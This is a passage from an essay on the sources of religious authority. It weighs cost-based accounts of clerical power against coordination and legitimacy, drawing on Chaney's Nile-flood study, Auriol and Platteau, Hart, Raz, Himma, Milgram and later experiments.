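In the model, a coin toss would work as well as the oracle. But the model leaves out a benefit of believing in the oracle. A man who loses a coin toss may ask for another, while a man who thinks the oracle is infallible has no reason to ask again. The theory shows how consulting an oracle could be useful to people who don't know why it works, but not that the Azande adopted or kept it for this reason.

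Coordination gives a priest power only if he has some choice about what to announce. If the oracle's answers are random, nobody controls who has to apologise. But if he can choose the answer, or decide what an unclear one means, he can favour his friends.

### What a sermon can cost a king

Joining a revolt is riskier than going to the wrong market. Suppose a townsman gains 10 if he joins a revolt that enough others join, loses 20 if he joins one that fails, and gets 0 if he stays home. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above two-thirds. If everyone puts the chance at 50%, they all stay home, even if they all want the revolt. A priest who calls for the revolt in front of a large congregation could raise their estimates above two-thirds, so that they all join.

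The priest's call would not be enough if people who stayed home shared the gains. A revolt that abolishes a tax, for example, abolishes it for everyone, so each person might prefer to let others take the risk. The rebels would then need to reward those who join or punish those who don't, as Oliver's students did.

A priest whose followers would revolt if he called on them has something to bargain with. Suppose a revolt would cost the ruler 100 and the priest 20. Under Nash's rule, the ruler should concede half the difference, or 40, to the priest to prevent it. The priest needs no soldiers and doesn't have to mention a revolt, as long as the ruler knows the priest could start one.

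The ruler's concession depends on how likely people are to follow the priest. If the priest loses 20 by calling for a revolt, whether or not people join, and they would join only half the time, the ruler's expected loss is 50 and the concession falls to 15. With a 90% chance of revolt the concession is 35, and with a 20% chance it is zero. The ruler can also reduce the concession by making it more dangerous for the priest to call for a revolt. If people were certain to follow the priest but he would lose 100 by calling on them, the ruler would have to concede nothing. These figures also assume the ruler believes the priest would carry out a threat that harms himself, and getting the ruler to believe this is the usual difficulty with such threats.

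Clergy should be stronger in years when people are hungry, even if nobody has become more religious. If a successful revolt would give a hungry townsman food as well as lower taxes, making it worth 30 to him instead of 10, he should join when he thinks the chance of success is above 40%.

### The judge and the Nile

Medieval Egypt provides a test of this prediction. Its harvests depended on the yearly flood of the Nile, and a very low or very high flood could ruin them. In *Revolt on the Nile*, Chaney (2013) used centuries of flood records to test whether bad floods made Egypt's highest religious authority, the chief judge, harder to dismiss. He argued that they did, because the judge was more likely to be able to coordinate a revolt after a bad flood.

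Chaney measured how far each flood was above or below the long-run trend, and counted the highest 5% and lowest 5% as shocks. His main sample runs from 1169 to 1425. Chaney's *Supplement to "Revolt on the Nile"* (2013) reports that no chief judge in that sample lost his post in a shock year, while a judge's chance of losing it in other years was about 24%. Comparing shock years with other years in the same decade gives a larger difference, 33.5 percentage points.

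The size of the effect depends on how one defines a shock, though all the estimates have the predicted sign. The difference falls to 23 points if the trend is a 25-year moving average instead of a straight line. It falls to 12 and 15 points with two other kinds of trend, and to about 10 points if the most extreme 15% of floods count as shocks. These last three estimates could be due to chance. Chaney replies that the other trends probably measure the shocks less accurately, and that historical evidence suggests only extreme floods caused much unrest.

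Chaney also found that religious construction rose relative to secular construction in shock years, which he took as another sign of the judge's influence. The gap between new religious and new secular buildings widened by about 0.8 standard deviations, a measure of how much the numbers usually vary from year to year. However, about half of this came from a fall in secular building, and the rise in religious building alone could be due to chance. The gap remained when Chaney left out buildings connected with death or with commerce, though the estimates were somewhat less precise, so it does not seem to come only from more tombs for famine victims or from merchants wanting fewer markets and bridges.

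One rival explanation is that disasters make people more pious, which makes rulers reluctant to dismiss a religious leader. Chaney tested this by counting references in a chronicle by the Egyptian historian al-Maqrizi. In shock years, references to high prices and unrest rose, while references to prayer fell. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a chronicler with riots to describe may have written less about prayer. References to Crusaders didn't change much, so foreign invasion is an unlikely cause.

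The best evidence against another explanation, that sultans were too busy during a famine to replace anybody, comes from differences among the judges. After 1265, Egypt had four chief judges, one for each main school of Sunni law. A shock made the judge of the Shafii school, the most senior of the four, 45 percentage points less likely to lose his post, but the Maliki judge only 11 points less likely. The other two saw no clear change. If the sultan had just been too busy, he should have left all four alone. The Shafii school had a large popular following in Egypt, so the difference fits the idea that a judge was safer if he could bring out a bigger crowd.

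In most of Chaney's estimates, the most extreme 5% of floods raised the chance of a change of sultan by 16 to 34 percentage points, although the estimate for the main sample alone is too imprecise to rely on. Before 1169, bad floods had no clear effect on the chief judge. For the last two centuries of that period, Egypt's rulers were Shia and most of their subjects were not, so the rulers' judge may have had less influence over a crowd.

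The results for very high floods fit the theory least well. References to unrest rose sharply after very low floods but hardly changed after very high ones, yet the data show no difference in how safe the judge was. Chaney suggests that a moderate risk of unrest may have been enough to make the sultan give the judge what he wanted. The concessions might also have prevented the unrest, leaving little for a chronicle to record. Both explanations are possible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because it then fits years with riots and years without them.

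Even if the judge's influence over the crowd protected him, he may not have threatened to stir it up. A hungry crowd might riot without encouragement, and a sultan would want to keep a judge who could calm it. Whether the judge was threatening to impose a cost or to withhold a benefit depends on what the crowd would have done without him. We can't tell which from the dismissal records, but in both cases the sultan would have been worse off without the judge's cooperation.

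### What it costs to buy the clergy

Rulers often pay for clerical support in advance. *Religious Co-option in Autocracy* (Auriol and Platteau, 2016) models an autocrat who wants to stay in power and make reforms that some clerics dislike. He can give the clerics money and privileges in return for their support, but the more they dislike his reforms, the more they demand.

The price of the clergy's consent depends on how they are organised. Suppose three clerics would accept a new divorce law for payments of 2, 4 and 9. If they belong to a church with a single head, the ruler can pay the head 15 in all and leave him to keep the others in line. If there is no head and the ruler has to offer every cleric the same amount, he must pay 9 each, or 27 in all, to win over all three. He could instead offer 4 each, which would win over two of them for 8 but leave the third free to denounce him, or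 he could drop the law.

Auriol and Platteau conclude that a decentralised clergy makes autocracies less stable. If the ruler chooses stability, he also makes fewer reforms than he would with a centralised church. Their main example of a decentralised religion is Islam, in which one cleric can issue a legal ruling that contradicts another's. They support the theory with historical cases and don't test it statistically.

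A ruler who wants peace has more trouble with a divided clergy than a united one, because he needs every popular preacher to keep quiet and each of them can hold out for more. A sinner, however, gains from having a choice of priests, since he needs only one to absolve him.

Clerics paid by a ruler may lose the followers who made them worth paying. In the Ottoman Empire, the sultan could dismiss religious officials at will, and they paid no tax on the income from their posts. By the eighteenth century, according to a historian whom Auriol and Platteau quote, they no longer protected the people from abuses of power. In Egypt, the leading religious institution, al-Azhar, forbade peace with Israel in 1962. In 1979 its head issued a ruling in favour of President Sadat's peace treaty with Israel. Egyptians who remembered the earlier ruling had some reason to think that the new one reflected the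 president's wishes.

Coups are also a greater danger to most autocrats than crowds are. Auriol and Platteau cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers deposed between 1945 and 2002. A cleric may therefore have more to offer a ruler if army officers also listen to him, as Hume's remark about the sultan's soldiers would suggest.

### Who can make a ruler legitimate?

Clerics can also help a ruler by persuading people that he has a right to rule. Greif and Rubin, in *Political Legitimacy in Historical Political Economy*, argue that legitimacy encourages people to obey without a threat of force, which makes governing cheaper. Legitimacy also involves coordination. Rubin (2025), in *Religion, political legitimacy, and complexity*, argues that people need common knowledge about who is legitimate and who is entitled to say so. A subject who privately thinks the king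 is a usurper learns that he may be alone in his opinion when he sees the archbishop crown the king before a cheering crowd.

A ruler who needs this service has to give clerics something in return, and they may ask for influence over policy. Rubin, in *Rulers, Religion, and Riches* (2017), argues that Muslim religious authorities had an important role in political bargaining in the Middle East and used it to block advances such as printing. He thinks this helps to explain why the region fell behind Europe economically. According to Chaney's (2017) review of the book, Rubin's view is that early history made Islam better suited than Christianity to legitimising rulers, so rulers in the Middle East gained more from clerical support. Bisin, Rubin and colleagues, in *Culture, Institutions & the Long Divergence*, develop a related explanation in a model that includes rulers, clerics, secular elites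 and the rest of society.

Rulers can sometimes get legitimacy from a source other than priests. Greif and Rubin (2024), in *Endogenous Political Legitimacy*, argue that England's Tudor monarchs had little legitimacy after the Reformation separated the English Church from Rome, so they promoted Parliament to gain more. Parliament then became a permanent part of English lawmaking. The bargaining power therefore belonged to whoever could make a ruler legitimate, whether priests or Parliament.

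Religion might also make a ruler's job easier for reasons other than coordination. In the model in *Why Did Pre-Modern States Adopt Big-God Religions?* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2019), believers value the ruler's prestige for its own sake, so they put less effort into protecting their output from his tax collectors. A lone believer would do this whatever his neighbours thought, whereas a follower in a pure coordination game would stop as soon as he expected the others to stop.

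### Are followers afraid of one another?

If the coordination account is right, a priest's power over a king differs from his power over his own followers. He can impose a cost on the king because his followers would revolt if he told them to. He may be unable to impose any cost on the followers by himself, but they obey him because each expects the others to. His power over the king depends on this second kind of power, which a researcher would miss by asking only whether priests can punish.

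A defender of the cost theory can reply that the followers still face costs, which come from one another. Mailath and colleagues describe an elderly mafia boss who orders a subordinate to kill an informer. The boss himself is too frail to hurt the subordinate. But the subordinate expects other gang members to kill him if he refuses, and they would do so because they fear one another too. The boss therefore seems to have the power to impose costs, even though someone else would do the killing.

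This reply works for the mafia and for the shunning that followed excommunication, but less well for the market. The villager who goes on the wrong day finds nobody to trade with, so he loses a benefit that depends on other people being there. His neighbours are not punishing him and may not notice that he is missing. If we call his loss an imposed cost, then anyone who sets a date for a party imposes costs on the people who turn up on another day.

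In the mafia case too, the boss's ability to impose costs depends on the gang continuing to follow his orders. If the members all began to expect one another to follow his nephew instead, the boss would lose his power immediately, even though he would be no weaker physically and the gang would have the same guns. The threat of death explains why each member obeys, given that the others do, but not why they obey this particular man. The cost theory therefore needs the coordination account even where followers are terrified.

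Neither kind of pressure from other people explains the parishioner who secretly stole money and returned it after confession. His neighbours could not have shunned him for keeping the money, because they didn't know about the theft and a priest must keep a confession secret. He also had no need to coordinate with them, because his decision to return it didn't depend on what he expected anyone else in the village to do.

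## Do followers obey because they think they should?

The parishioner may have returned the money because he thought he ought to do what the priest told him. If so, the priest had authority over him, because the parishioner took the instruction as a reason to act, apart from any penalty. Many philosophers think this kind of power differs from the ability to impose costs. A defender of the cost theory can answer that a man who disobeys a priest he respects will feel guilty, and that guilt is a cost like any other.

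### The gunman

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money. We would say that the man was obliged to hand it over, but not that he had an obligation to. Saying he was obliged is mainly a claim about what he believed and why he acted, while saying he had an obligation applies a rule to his case and can be true whatever he believes. Someone called up for military service still has an obligation to report even if he has no chance of being punished because he has left the country or bribed the police.

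In the earlier condition for compliance, (p − q) × h > c, such a man's p is zero, so fear gives him no reason to report. Hart used cases like this against the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who defined obligation by the chance of suffering for disobedience. Hart also objected that Austin's definition leaves out how people who accept a rule use it. They can predict that an offender will suffer, but they also treat his offence as the justification for making him suffer.

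The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) adds that committing murder and going to prison is not a legally acceptable alternative to refraining from murder. If people were only required to obey or accept the penalty, a murderer who served his sentence would have done all that the law required. The highest courts also have a duty to apply the law, although nobody punishes them for failing to.

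Hart was arguing about what an obligation is, so his argument can't explain why people comply. One man may pay his rent only because he fears eviction, while a swindler with the same obligation leaves without paying and feels no pressure. To explain their behaviour, we need to know whether they accept the rule as a standard for judging themselves and others, which Hart called taking the internal point of view.

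Hart's account of obligation includes costs. He thought people speak of obligations when serious social pressure backs a rule, and he allowed that this pressure may depend heavily on shame, remorse and guilt. The cost theorist can therefore accept much of what Hart says about rules and still claim that people follow them to avoid these feelings.

### Authority without force or argument

In *Between Past and Future* (1961), the political theorist Hannah Arendt separated authority from coercion completely. In her view, a ruler who has to use force has lost his authority. She also excluded persuasion, because people who argue with each other do so as equals, whereas authority requires that both the person who commands and the person who obeys accept the hierarchy and their places in it. By this definition, a priest who convinces a thief that the owner needs the money has influenced him without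 using authority.

Arendt also held that authority comes from a source outside the ruler, such as God's commandments, which people can use to judge him. This suggests that authority has limits that a gunman's power doesn't. A parishioner might obey a priest who tells him to return stolen money, because they both accept the commandment against stealing, but might refuse if the priest told him to steal. But limits alone don't prove that people obey out of respect. The power of Emerson's university dean was also limited, but by what the faculty was willing to support.

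In the late fifth century, Pope Gelasius I distinguished the sacred authority of popes from the royal power of emperors. Arendt thought the Church had claimed the kind of authority the Roman Senate once had and left power to princes. But she argued that the Church diluted this authority by adopting a detailed doctrine of hell, because the fear of eternal suffering brought an element of violence into religion.

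Her strict definition is hard to apply to people with mixed motives, such as a medieval villager who respected his priest and also feared hell. He might have obeyed for either reason, like the man who halted for the armed sentry.

### Obeying without weighing

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had a more precise idea of how a command could work without a threat. He argued that a command from an authority should replace some of a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. *The Nature of Authority* (Himma, 2024) quotes Raz's example of Jeremy, a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy good reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that his friend may be right, but thinks it is not for him to decide what is best.

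Suppose Jeremy's reasons for taking the van have a weight of 4 and his reasons against it have a weight of 7. If the order adds 5 to the reasons for taking it, the total is 9 to 7, and he obeys. But if his friend's arguments raise the weight of the reasons against it to 10, he should disobey. If the order instead excludes the kind of reasons his friend is offering, better arguments of that kind don't affect what he should do. Raz did not think that orders exclude every reason, so in his view a soldier could still refuse to commit an atrocity.

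In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz says his theory was meant to explain what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His main answer was that this can be justified if a person would better do what he already has reason to do by following the authority than by deciding for himself.

Suppose a parishioner is right 70% of the time about what he owes other people, and his priest is right 90% of the time. If he follows the priest only when they agree, he is always acting on his own judgment and will still be right 70% of the time. If he always follows the priest, he will be right 90% of the time. He can therefore have a good reason to obey even when he thinks the priest is wrong and the priest can't punish him.

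This account explains when people should obey but doesn't show how often they obey for this reason. Himma doubts that commands ever need to exclude reasons. He argues that Jeremy could reach the same decision by giving the order so much weight that only an exceptional reason, such as preventing a gross injustice, could outweigh it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics think a command creates only a rebuttable presumption against considering competing reasons.

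### Does authority need a sanction?

Himma's own theory seems to support the view that power rests on costs, because he argues that no command is authoritative unless the threat of a sanction backs it. He counts any unwelcome consequence as a sanction, however mild, if it is reasonably likely to deter enough disobedience for the authority to achieve its basic aims. A teacher's ability to give a failing grade is enough.

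But Himma thinks authority requires more than the ability to impose a sanction. The person giving the command must claim a right to give it, and that claim must be plausible under a system of norms that the subjects accept or at least go along with. The command must also create an obligation. A robber can impose a sanction but meets neither of these other conditions, so Himma agrees with Hart on this point.

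His main argument for requiring a sanction works by elimination:

1. An authoritative command always gives people a reason to comply.
2. The reasons that motivate people come from morality, self-interest or beauty.
3. Some authorities command wicked acts, so the reason to comply can't always be a moral one, and beauty has nothing to do with it.
4. The reason must therefore come from self-interest, and only the threat of a sanction can guarantee one.

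The fourth step is open to doubt. The priest threatened no one when he announced that the market would be on Thursday, but he gave the villagers a self-interested reason to come that day. Himma could reply that the priest was only making an announcement, not telling people what they must do. Himma makes a similar point about Raz's example of a society of angels, who would need no punishments but might still need a rule about which side of the road to drive on. He thinks such a system would contain too little to count as law.

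Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show why a particular person obeys. A judge can imprison a witness who refuses to answer, but the witness may answer because she respects the court. Himma analyses what people mean by "authority", partly by using dictionaries, and he accepts that people may have other reasons to comply.

Himma's theory leaves out power that doesn't depend on sanctions, as his reply to the philosopher David Estlund shows. Estlund pointed out that people can be morally bound to follow instructions even when there is no sanction for ignoring them. One such case is a passer-by directing traffic around a car accident. Himma answers that she has no authority until a police officer deputises her and lets her issue fines. But drivers who follow her signals do something they would not otherwise have done, so by Dahl's definition she has power over them before the officer arrives.

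Himma would probably compare a priest who can't punish anyone to an oncologist, whose expertise gives patients a reason to believe her but who can't order them to have treatment. If the comparison holds, a parishioner's obedience would not be an example of what Himma calls authority, but it would still need an explanation that doesn't involve a sanction.

### When nobody is watching

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five bases of power, and Raven later added a sixth, information. They distinguished kinds of power by whether they depend on surveillance. They argued that influence through rewards and coercion does, since people can't reward or punish behavior they don't know about. Influence through the other bases can continue when nobody is watching.

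| Base of power | Why a parishioner might return stolen money | Does the priest need to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The priest will expel him if he keeps it | Yes |
| Reward | The priest will find him a job if he returns it | Yes |
| Legitimacy | He thinks the priest has a right to tell him what to do | No |
| Expertise | He thinks the priest knows what is right | No |
| Reference | He admires the priest and wants to be like him | No |
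| Information | The priest has shown him how much the owner needs it | No |

Some motives are harder to classify than the table suggests. *Mechanisms of Social Control* counts the disapproval of someone we value highly as a form of coercion. It also applies legitimacy to duties that don't depend on official positions, such as returning a favour, making up for harm and helping people who depend on us. People who fail in these duties often feel guilty. Surveillance helps distinguish fear of disapproval from guilt, because someone who fears only a priest's disapproval has no reason to obey when the priest won't find out, while someone who would feel guilty still does. This test works less well for believers who think God sees everything, since they never consider themselves unobserved.

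*Mechanisms of Social Control* cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as a vivid example of legitimate power, but obedience in them depended partly on whether the experimenter was in the room. The experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. He could not punish participants for refusing, and they could keep their payment either way. When he was in the room, 26 of 40 participants continued to the strongest shock. When he gave his orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 did, and some of the others secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered.

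If participants had obeyed only because they thought the experimenter had a right to command, his leaving the room should have made little difference. Many probably wanted to avoid an unpleasant confrontation with him, a cost he could impose by being there. His presence may also have made his position seem more important. But nine people went on giving shocks when they could easily have pretended to, so fear of a confrontation doesn't explain all of the obedience.

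### Taxpayers in Chomland

Psychologists compared coercive and legitimate power more directly in four experiments with a total of 720 students. Three were about taxes and one was about insurance claims. In the tax experiments, participants imagined being self-employed in a fictional country called Chomland. Different groups read different descriptions of its tax authority. For example, some read that it was known for hard sanctions and others that it was known for lenient ones.

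In the first experiment, participants owed 40% of their income in tax and had a 15% chance of an audit. Anyone caught evading paid the missing tax plus a fine of the same amount. The researchers paid participants real money according to their decisions in one randomly chosen round.

Under these rules, participants kept more on average by evading the tax. A participant who earned 100 and paid the full tax kept 60. If he paid nothing, he had an 85% chance of keeping 100 and a 15% chance of ending with 20, an average of 88. In the condition for compliance, the expected penalty was 0.15 × 80, or 12, while the cost of complying was 40. Someone who cared only about his average income would have paid no tax, so the expected penalty alone can't explain honest payments.

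In related work with these experiments, coercive and legitimate power both increased the tax that people paid, but they affected attitudes differently, much as we would expect from theories of authority. Coercive power made participants more likely to say that they would pay because they had to and that the authority and taxpayers had a hostile relationship. Legitimate power increased their trust in the authority and their willingness to cooperate voluntarily.

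Legitimate power also made participants feel more forced to comply, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps participants thought a competent authority would be better at catching them, even though they knew the chance of an audit. Only trust based on particular reasons, such as the authority giving competent advice, explained the effect of power on people's intention to cooperate; feeling forced and feeling willing did not.

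These results are weaker evidence for a sense of duty than they first appear. The researchers treated legitimate power as a combination of rightful position, expertise, useful information and people's identification with the authority. To measure voluntary cooperation, they asked, among other things, whether people would pay because the authority supports taxpayers who make honest mistakes. Someone who agrees may be grateful for help, or hope to get it, without believing that the authority has a right to give orders. Intentions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the three tax experiments, they correlated with actual payments at between 0.58 and 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match.

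### A cleric asks for money

An experiment in Afghanistan by Luke Condra, Mohammad Isaqzadeh and Sera Linardi tested religious influence more directly. A man asked day labourers for a donation, appearing to some as a cleric and to others as an ordinary civilian. The labourers were more willing to give to the cleric. This suggests that a cleric's position can influence people even when he threatens no penalty.

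The experiment doesn't show that the labourers gave out of obedience. They may have trusted a cleric more than a stranger to pass the money on, which would make his influence closer to expertise than to a right to command. Or they may have been embarrassed to refuse him in person. A version in which labourers gave in private would help to rule out embarrassment. Researchers could test the role of trust by asking the cleric and the civilian to each collect for a hospital that would confirm every donation.

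### Respect and fear

People also defer to those they admire. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that humans have two kinds of status. Dominance comes from force or the threat of it, and other animals have it too. Prestige is deference people freely give to someone with valuable skills or knowledge, partly to get close enough to learn from him. A young hunter might carry an expert's equipment in return for the chance to watch him hunt.

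Bargaining may partly explain deference to prestige too. The expert can send the young hunter away, so the hunter may be obeying to keep a benefit that the expert could withhold. But that threat matters less if the hunter can learn just as much by watching from a distance. If he still does what the expert asks, something else must explain it, such as admiration. Dominance and prestige should also affect people's movements differently, since people tend to avoid those they fear and seek out those they admire.

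In 2020, Patrick Durkee, Aaron Lukaszewski and David Buss tested whether status depends more on giving benefits or on inflicting costs. They asked 515 Americans how much each of 240 characteristics would affect a person's ability and willingness to help or harm others. Separate groups totaling 2,751 people in 14 countries rated how much the same characteristics would raise or lower a person's status.

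When the researchers looked at helping and harming separately, characteristics associated with each were linked to higher status. But many characteristics, such as physical strength, can make a person better at both. When they considered the two together, helping explained most of the differences in status, and harming explained little or nothing. People therefore seem to give little respect to someone who can only hurt them.

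This counts against the idea that status in general comes from the ability to impose costs. It is weaker evidence about power, because someone can get his way without being respected, as a mugger does. The study also collected people's opinions of characteristics and did not observe anyone obeying.

### Changing what people want

In *Power* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. In the first, A wins an open disagreement with B, as in Dahl's study of senators. In the second, A keeps B's complaint from coming up for a decision. In the third, A shapes what B wants so that B has no complaint to make, and A needs neither a threat nor a command.

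Suppose a landlord wants his tenants to accept low wages. He could threaten to evict anyone who asks for more, or keep the village council from discussing wages. But if a preacher has convinced the tenants that wanting more money is sinful, the landlord may not need to do either. In the condition for compliance, the sermons have reduced c, the tenants' cost of complying. If c falls to zero, they will accept the wages without any threat.

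This is a serious problem for the claim that power is fundamentally the ability to impose costs. It is also hard to test, because we can't observe whether the tenants would have been content without the sermons. Lukes suggested looking at what people do when the powerful lose some of their control. He pointed to low-caste Hindus who converted to religions that promised equality when they had the chance, which suggests that they had not fully accepted their position.

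However, such conversions could also mean that the people had disliked their position all along and had obeyed out of fear. They would then be evidence of hidden threats, not of power over what people want. The clearest evidence for Lukes's third dimension would come from people whose wants changed only after someone set out to change them, and stayed the same once it was safe to ask for more.

A priest can use this kind of power long before a parishioner confesses to him. If he taught the parishioner in childhood that theft is wrong, he may have helped create the guilt that led to the confession.

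### Is guilt a cost?

The cost theorist can try to explain all these cases as responses to costs, since each person would lose something by disobeying. On this account, the parishioner returns the money to avoid guilt, the soldier obeys to keep his self-respect, and the young hunter follows the expert to avoid losing his guidance.

Let g be how bad the parishioner would feel about keeping the money. He should return it if

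(p − q) × h + g > c

Suppose he has stolen 100 and the priest can't punish him, so the first term is zero. The theorist concludes that g was more than 100 if he returns the money and less if he keeps it. The theory fits both cases because the only evidence for g is what he did. It would also fit if he gave 100 to a beggar or spent it on his daughter's birthday, even though nobody would have power over him in those cases.

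The theory can make a real prediction if we measure guilt separately. Suppose the parishioner has had several chances to make up for similar wrongs and has never been willing to give up more than 40 to do so. We could then predict that he will keep the 100 if he has only his own conscience to worry about. If he returned it, we would need another explanation.

We also have to show that the priest controls the guilt. Suppose the thought of keeping the money was as bad for the parishioner as losing 40, and became as bad as losing 120 after the priest told him to return it. The priest has then raised the cost of keeping it by 80. This looks more like an imposed cost, because it has a baseline and someone who caused it. But a robber's order would not have made the parishioner feel guilty about disobeying. The priest's words have this effect because the parishioner thinks the priest has a right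 to instruct him or knows what is right. Guilt may move him to return the money, but this belief gives the priest power over his guilt.

Guilt also works differently from a threat. A threatener has to be willing to carry out his threat, whereas the parishioner will feel guilty whether or not the priest does anything more. A threat can also usually be used to back many demands. The professor who threatened to fail Jones could have demanded an essay as well. But if the priest told the parishioner to paint his house for nothing, the parishioner might not feel guilty about refusing, because he doesn't think priests are entitled to free painting. So a priest who can inspire 120 worth of guilt about theft may have no bargaining power over anything else.

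The loss of guidance counts as a withheld benefit if the expert can stop teaching the young hunter. But when a patient ignores her oncologist and gets sicker, the oncologist has not imposed that cost. The oncologist took nothing from her, and the cancer would have harmed her even if they had never met.

### How to tell the difference

The simplest way to test whether the parishioner fears the priest is to make sure the priest can't learn what he does. Suppose he confesses in a city where nobody knows him, to a priest he will never see again, who absolves him at once and asks him to return the money when he gets home. The priest can no longer punish him, reward him or show disapproval. If people like him return money as often as those whose own priest will ask about it next week, the priest's sanctions probably matter little. If they return it half as often, his sanctions or disapproval probably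 account for much of the difference.

This comparison would not separate respect for the priest from a general belief that stealing is wrong. To do that, we would need similar thieves who confess but receive no instruction about the money. If 60% return the money when told to and 45% return it without being told, Dahl's measure of the priest's power is 0.15, even though most of those who obeyed would have returned it anyway.

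Researchers can also study whether people keep complying after a penalty ends. People who complied only because of the penalty should stop once they know it is gone. Some may continue out of habit, so newcomers who never faced the penalty provide better evidence. If newcomers comply as much as everyone else, the old penalty is unlikely to be the reason, though they may be copying their neighbours.

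Penalties can weaken a sense of duty as well as add to it. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, more parents came late, and they continued to do so about as often after the centres dropped it. One explanation is that parents had felt they owed it to the teachers to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. A penalty can therefore make people less obedient if it replaces a stronger motive.

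Finally, we can look at people who are free to leave. A believer who could join another church without losing friends, work or the sacraments has little to fear from his priest. If he stays and keeps obeying, the threat of punishment or of losing a benefit doesn't explain his obedience well. But the people who stay are not a random sample. If a priest has 100 followers and the 30 who don't obey him all leave as soon as they can, the share who obey rises from 70% to 100% without anyone becoming more obedient. Researchers would have to follow all 100 and compare what each person did before and after leaving became easy.
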